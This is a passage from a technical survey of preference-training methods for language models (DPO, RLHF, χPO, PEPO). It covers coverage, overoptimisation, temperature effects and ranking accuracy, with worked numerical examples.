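In the lower right case, the two methods produce equally good policies if the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy can implicitly. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, a reward model limited to scores of the form (u, −u, 0) would learn u = 1 from comparisons between responses 1 and 3, and reinforcement learning would then reach the same bad policy as DPO.

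Shi and colleagues argue that the policy class is more likely to be the limiting factor, because the policy has a harder function to learn. A reward model only scores complete responses, whereas a policy has to choose each token according to its action value, which depends on the score and on how the reference model would continue from there. Even a simple score can lead to complicated action values. On the other hand, developers sometimes use reward models much smaller than the policy, and they cite one case where the reward model had 6 billion parameters and the policy had 175 billion.

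The experiments compared two-stage RLHF with DPO on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, and treated an existing harmlessness classifier as the true score. Freezing the first half of the policy's layers weakened the policy, and training only the reward model's last block and output layer weakened the reward model. Two-stage RLHF did better with the weak policy and DPO did better with the weak reward model, as the theory predicts. DPO also did better when both were weak. The experiments used an online form of DPO, three random seeds and a model that is very small by current standards, so they confirm the direction of the effects but provide little evidence of their size in practice.

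Online sampling can help a limited policy because it changes which pairs the raters compare. In the three-response example, drawing both responses from the current policy after every update leads to θ ≈ −0.87, where the average reward minus the penalty is 2.152, close to the 2.154 achieved by the best policy in the class. But Shi and colleagues construct a task in which online DPO ends at the same inferior policy as ordinary DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its updates follow the true objective.

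### Data that cover only some responses

Even a sufficiently flexible model can fail if the comparisons leave out important responses. Reinforcement learning theory measures this risk with a coverage coefficient. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, define it as

C(π) = E[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], with y drawn from π

for a dataset whose responses come from the reference model. The coefficient is 1 if π equals the reference model, and it grows when π often gives responses that are rare in the data. For the traveller with the cancelled train, the optimal policy (0.360, 0.587, 0.053) has a coefficient of 1.42, so the data say a lot about it. A policy that always expresses sympathy has a coefficient of 5, because the reference model does so only one time in five.

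How much data a method needs depends on which policies the data must cover. For DPO, theoretical guarantees depend on the largest coverage coefficient of any policy in the class, since training might end at a policy that the data hardly cover. A pessimistic method, which lowers a response's estimated score when little data supports the estimate, needs good coverage only of the policy it is meant to match. The practical risk of poor coverage is overoptimisation, in which the loss keeps improving while the quality of the responses falls.

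The KL penalty is supposed to prevent this, but Huang and colleagues argue that it is too weak. Suppose the reference model gives a response a probability of 0.001, and a chance error in a few labels makes it look excellent. A policy that always gives this response has a coverage coefficient of 1,000, but at β = 0.1 its KL penalty is only 0.1 × log 1,000, or 0.69 points. Because the penalty grows with the logarithm of the coefficient, it barely reflects how poorly the data cover the policy.

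#### The χ² penalty

Huang and colleagues add a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which equals (C(π) − 1)/2 and therefore grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient. In the example above it would be about 50 points. Their method, χPO, changes one expression in the DPO loss. The implicit reward becomes

r̂(x, y) = β · [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) + log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))]

The log-ratio comes from the KL penalty and the plain ratio from the χ² penalty. The optimal policy has one unknown constant per prompt, which cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, as the partition function does. The KL penalty is still needed because a χ² penalty alone can make the optimal policy give a response zero probability, and the equation relating score to probability no longer holds there.

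Under the KL penalty alone, the optimal policy can multiply a response's probability by as much as exp(R/β), where R is the range of the scores. Under the combined penalty, the factor is at most 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

For the traveller at β = 1, this restraint also makes the assistant give the advice more often than it asks the better question: the optimal policy under the combined penalty is about (0.460, 0.438, 0.102). A smaller β would correct this but weaken the protection against errors.

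Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, the average reward of χPO's policy falls short of that of any comparison policy π′ by at most an amount of order

V · e^(2R) · √(C(π′) · log(N/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of comparisons, N the number of policies in the class, δ the probability that the bound fails, and V a limit on the differences between implicit rewards. The only coverage term in the bound is the comparison policy's. The theorem still assumes that the policy class contains the optimum for the new penalty and that the reference model generated the responses. The best β depends on a coverage coefficient that nobody knows in advance. The factor e^(2R) is about 22,000 for scores with a range of 5, so the bound is more useful for comparing methods than for deciding how much data to collect.

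They also show that adding a fine-tuning loss to DPO, another common remedy, does not give this kind of guarantee unless the policy class is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of its policies. Language models don't satisfy this condition.

#### Agreement between several models

Preference datasets often contain responses from other models, some of them proprietary, so developers can't compute how likely each response was under the distribution that produced it. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) propose PEPO for this case in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. PEPO divides the data into separate parts and trains a small add-on to the same base model on each part, with a slightly more cautious version of the DPO loss. To generate a response, it corrects each resulting model's probabilities for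 that model's unknown constant for the prompt, gives each candidate the lowest corrected probability from any of the models, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose one model learns probabilities of (0.35, 0.60, 0.05) for the traveller's three responses and another learns (0.152, 0.248, 0.600). The second model fits comparisons of the first two responses but has drifted towards sympathy. If we ignore the correction, taking the smaller probability for each response gives 0.152, 0.248 and 0.05, which rescale to (0.338, 0.551, 0.111). The second model's error largely disappears because the first model doesn't share it. If both had drifted in the same way, their agreement would have hidden the error.

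Rescaling would require a sum over all responses. PEPO can avoid this by drawing a response from one model and accepting it with a probability that depends on how far the other models agree. In this example, it would accept 45% of draws. The acceptance rate may be far lower for long responses, so the main experiments combine the models token by token, which is faster but does not follow the theory exactly.

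Barla and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback and measured how often a judge preferred each trained model's responses to those of its starting model. DPO's win rate rose for a few passes through the data and then fell sharply, and stopping at the lowest validation loss did not select the best model. The table gives each method's win rate in percent at its best point.

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with fine-tuning loss |
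|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.1 | 70.7 | 69.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2 | 82.8 | 72.4 |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so PEPO's leads are unlikely to be due to chance. UltraFeedback's responses come from many models, which violates an assumption of χPO's guarantee. Barla and colleagues expect the gap to narrow when the reference model generates the responses.

PEPO's guarantee covers only the tabular case, where every response has its own adjustable probability. The error bound grows with the number of possible responses, which makes it meaningless for text of any length. Barla and colleagues say the most important open question is how to prove a guarantee for general policy classes when the data source is unknown. PEPO also produces a sampling procedure instead of a single set of weights, so developers can use it only as the last stage of training.

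### Which responses the raters compare

Whether a response becomes more probable also depends on the other responses in the dataset. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) derive a rule for a single update, under which a response gains probability if its true win rate against the responses it is compared with in the data exceeds the win rate that the current model implies.

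At the start of training, the model implies a win rate of 50% for every pair. The traveller's advice wins 73.1% of its comparisons with the expression of sympathy and 26.9% of those with the question. The first update therefore makes the advice more probable if the dataset pairs it mostly with sympathy, and less probable if the dataset pairs it mostly with the question. An increase is wrong, because the optimal policy gives the advice less probability than the reference model does. Later updates correct this only if the data contain the missing comparisons.

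The rule leaves out how training on one response affects others. Kim and colleagues saw the predicted changes when they trained on a single pair, except that a response similar in meaning to the preferred one also gained probability. When they trained on many pairs together, many preferred responses lost probability. They recommend adding better responses to the data and sampling new ones as the model improves. Sampling only from the starting model is not enough. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) constructs a case in which every response in the data comes from that model and the loss improves, yet the trained model usually gives a much worse response that the starting model would never have produced.

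### Guarantees when feedback continues

The theory is more encouraging when the model can keep collecting feedback on its own responses. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) studies the single-response problem with a KL penalty. In each round, a simple algorithm estimates the scores from all earlier feedback, computes the policy that would be optimal if those estimates were correct, and draws a response from it. It adds no bonus for trying responses whose scores are uncertain.

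It still explores, because the optimal policy under a KL penalty never gives zero probability to a response that the reference model can produce. If a good response received a low estimate by accident, the policy continues to try it occasionally and the error shrinks. Wang and colleagues measure regret, the total shortfall on the penalised objective over T rounds. For direct scores between 0 and 1, it grows no faster than

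(1/β) · e^(2/β) · log T · log(N·T/δ)

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The average shortfall per round therefore falls almost as fast as 1/T. They extend the result to Bradley-Terry comparisons.

The constant includes the factor (1/β) · e^(2/β), which is 7.4 at β = 1 and almost five billion at β = 0.1, so the guarantee is informative only when the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model. With a weaker penalty, an algorithm that deliberately tries uncertain responses has the better bound. The proof also assumes that the candidate reward functions include the true one, so it doesn't cover model classes too limited to represent it.

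### The reference model's habits

Even with perfect data and a flexible policy, training reaches the optimal policy π*, which combines the raters' scores with the reference model's probabilities. At β = 0.1, a one-point lead in score raises a response's log-probability by 10 relative to the other response. If the reference model's log-probability for the better response is 20 lower, π* still makes it less probable than the other, by a factor of e¹⁰.

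Yang and colleagues measured the contributions of the reward and the reference model on preference pairs. The reward's contribution averaged 0.20, while the reference model's had a standard deviation of 46.69. For nearly half of the pairs, the reference model assigned a higher probability to the wrong response, and the reward was too small to reverse the order. Length probably explains much of the spread, because long responses tend to have much lower probabilities than short ones.

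Yang and colleagues also trained with DPO on correct pairs, using reference models prepared with part of the preferences reversed. Performance dropped at all three levels of corruption they tried, so correct labels did not fully undo the reference model's wrong ranking.

### What temperature does to the trained policy

Developers seldom sample from the trained policy exactly as it is. A temperature T below 1 favours more probable outputs. Applied to complete responses, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales, which for the optimal policy gives

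π_T(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1/T) · exp(r(x, y)/(βT))

Lowering the temperature reduces the penalty coefficient from β to βT and also exaggerates the reference model's tendencies. The difference is visible for the traveller at β = 1.

| Policy | Advice | Question | Sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| π*, sampled at T = 1 | 0.360 | 0.587 | 0.053 |
| π*, sampled at T = 0.5 | 0.272 | 0.723 | 0.006 |
| Optimal policy for β = 0.5, sampled at T = 1 | 0.182 | 0.808 | 0.010 |

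Both changes make the question more likely, but lowering the temperature has a smaller effect because it also strengthens the reference model's bias towards the advice. At T = 0.5, the average reward rises from 1.53 to 1.72, while the penalised objective falls from 1.329 to 1.268. This is an improvement if the developer wanted the penalty only as a protection during training, but not if they wanted it for its own sake.

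A low temperature can also reduce the reward. At β = 3 the optimal policy is (0.471, 0.394, 0.135), so the advice is the most likely response. The average reward rises from 1.26 at T = 1 to 1.35 at T = 0.5, mostly because the expression of sympathy becomes less likely. As T approaches zero, the assistant always gives the advice and the reward falls to 1. Lowering the temperature can't change the order of two responses, so it amplifies any ranking error that the reference model left in the policy.

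#### Temperature applied to tokens

The formula for π_T describes complete responses, but ordinary software applies the temperature to one token at a time. Suppose a model begins a response with "Which" 40% of the time and "You" 60% of the time. After "Which" it always continues the same way, and after "You" there are three equally likely continuations. The complete responses have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2.

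At T = 0.5, applying temperature to complete responses squares these numbers to 0.16, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04, so the model begins with "Which" in 0.16/0.28 = 57% of cases. Applying temperature to tokens squares the probabilities of the first words, 0.4 and 0.6, so the model begins with "Which" in only 0.16/0.52 = 31% of cases, and the other first word is more likely.

*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the general reason the two procedures can produce different results. Both raise the response's probability to the power 1/T, but the first then divides by one constant for all responses, while the second divides by a separate constant at every token. The results agree only if the product of the per-token constants is the same for every response.

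Applying the temperature to complete responses would require an extra factor for each candidate token, which *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) writes as a sum over everything that could follow:

H(token) = Σ π(continuation | text so far, token)^(1/T)

In the example, H is 1 for "Which" and 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3 for "You". Ordinary token-level temperature sampling leaves this factor out because computing it requires considering every continuation. According to *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), the exact procedure favours tokens with a few very likely continuations, whereas token-level temperature favours tokens with many less likely ones. An answer that the model can word in many ways is therefore more likely under token-level temperature than under the exact procedure. Changing β in the training objective would not generally reproduce this effect, so a developer who trains at one temperature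 and deploys at another has no simple formula for the policy that users see.

### How often trained models rank pairs as raters do

A direct test is to take pairs of responses that raters have judged and count how often the trained model gives the preferred response a higher probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) calls this ranking accuracy and reports that most leading preference-trained models of the time scored below 60% on common preference datasets, where guessing would give 50%.

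The study also calculates the accuracy that each model would reach if it optimised the DPO or RLHF objective perfectly. Actual models fell well short of this, which the study attributes to the DPO loss rarely correcting even mild ranking errors in the reference model. The gradient helps explain why. If the reference model's log-probability for the preferred response is 50 lower than for the rejected one and β is 0.1, the implicit rewards must differ by 5 before the order changes. By then the pair's weight in the gradient has fallen from 0.5 to less than 0.01, so training on that pair almost stops before it corrects the ranking.

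Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest a different explanation, since a perfectly optimised policy would also misrank nearly half of their pairs. Both results depend on the assumed size of the score differences. If a single label counts as a unanimous preference, the optimal policy ranks the pair correctly regardless of the reference model, so a misranked pair is a failure of training. But if raters prefer one response only slightly, the optimal policy may misrank the pair too.

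DPO can also learn the raters' choices and still have low ranking accuracy, because the loss fits those choices with the implicit reward, and a response can have a high implicit reward while remaining improbable. A model with low accuracy may still write good responses, since the pairs may consist of texts that it would almost never produce. The 2024 study found a strong correlation between ranking accuracy and win rate only while the trained model was close to its reference model. To evaluate a model that has moved further away, developers have to judge new responses generated at the temperature users will get.
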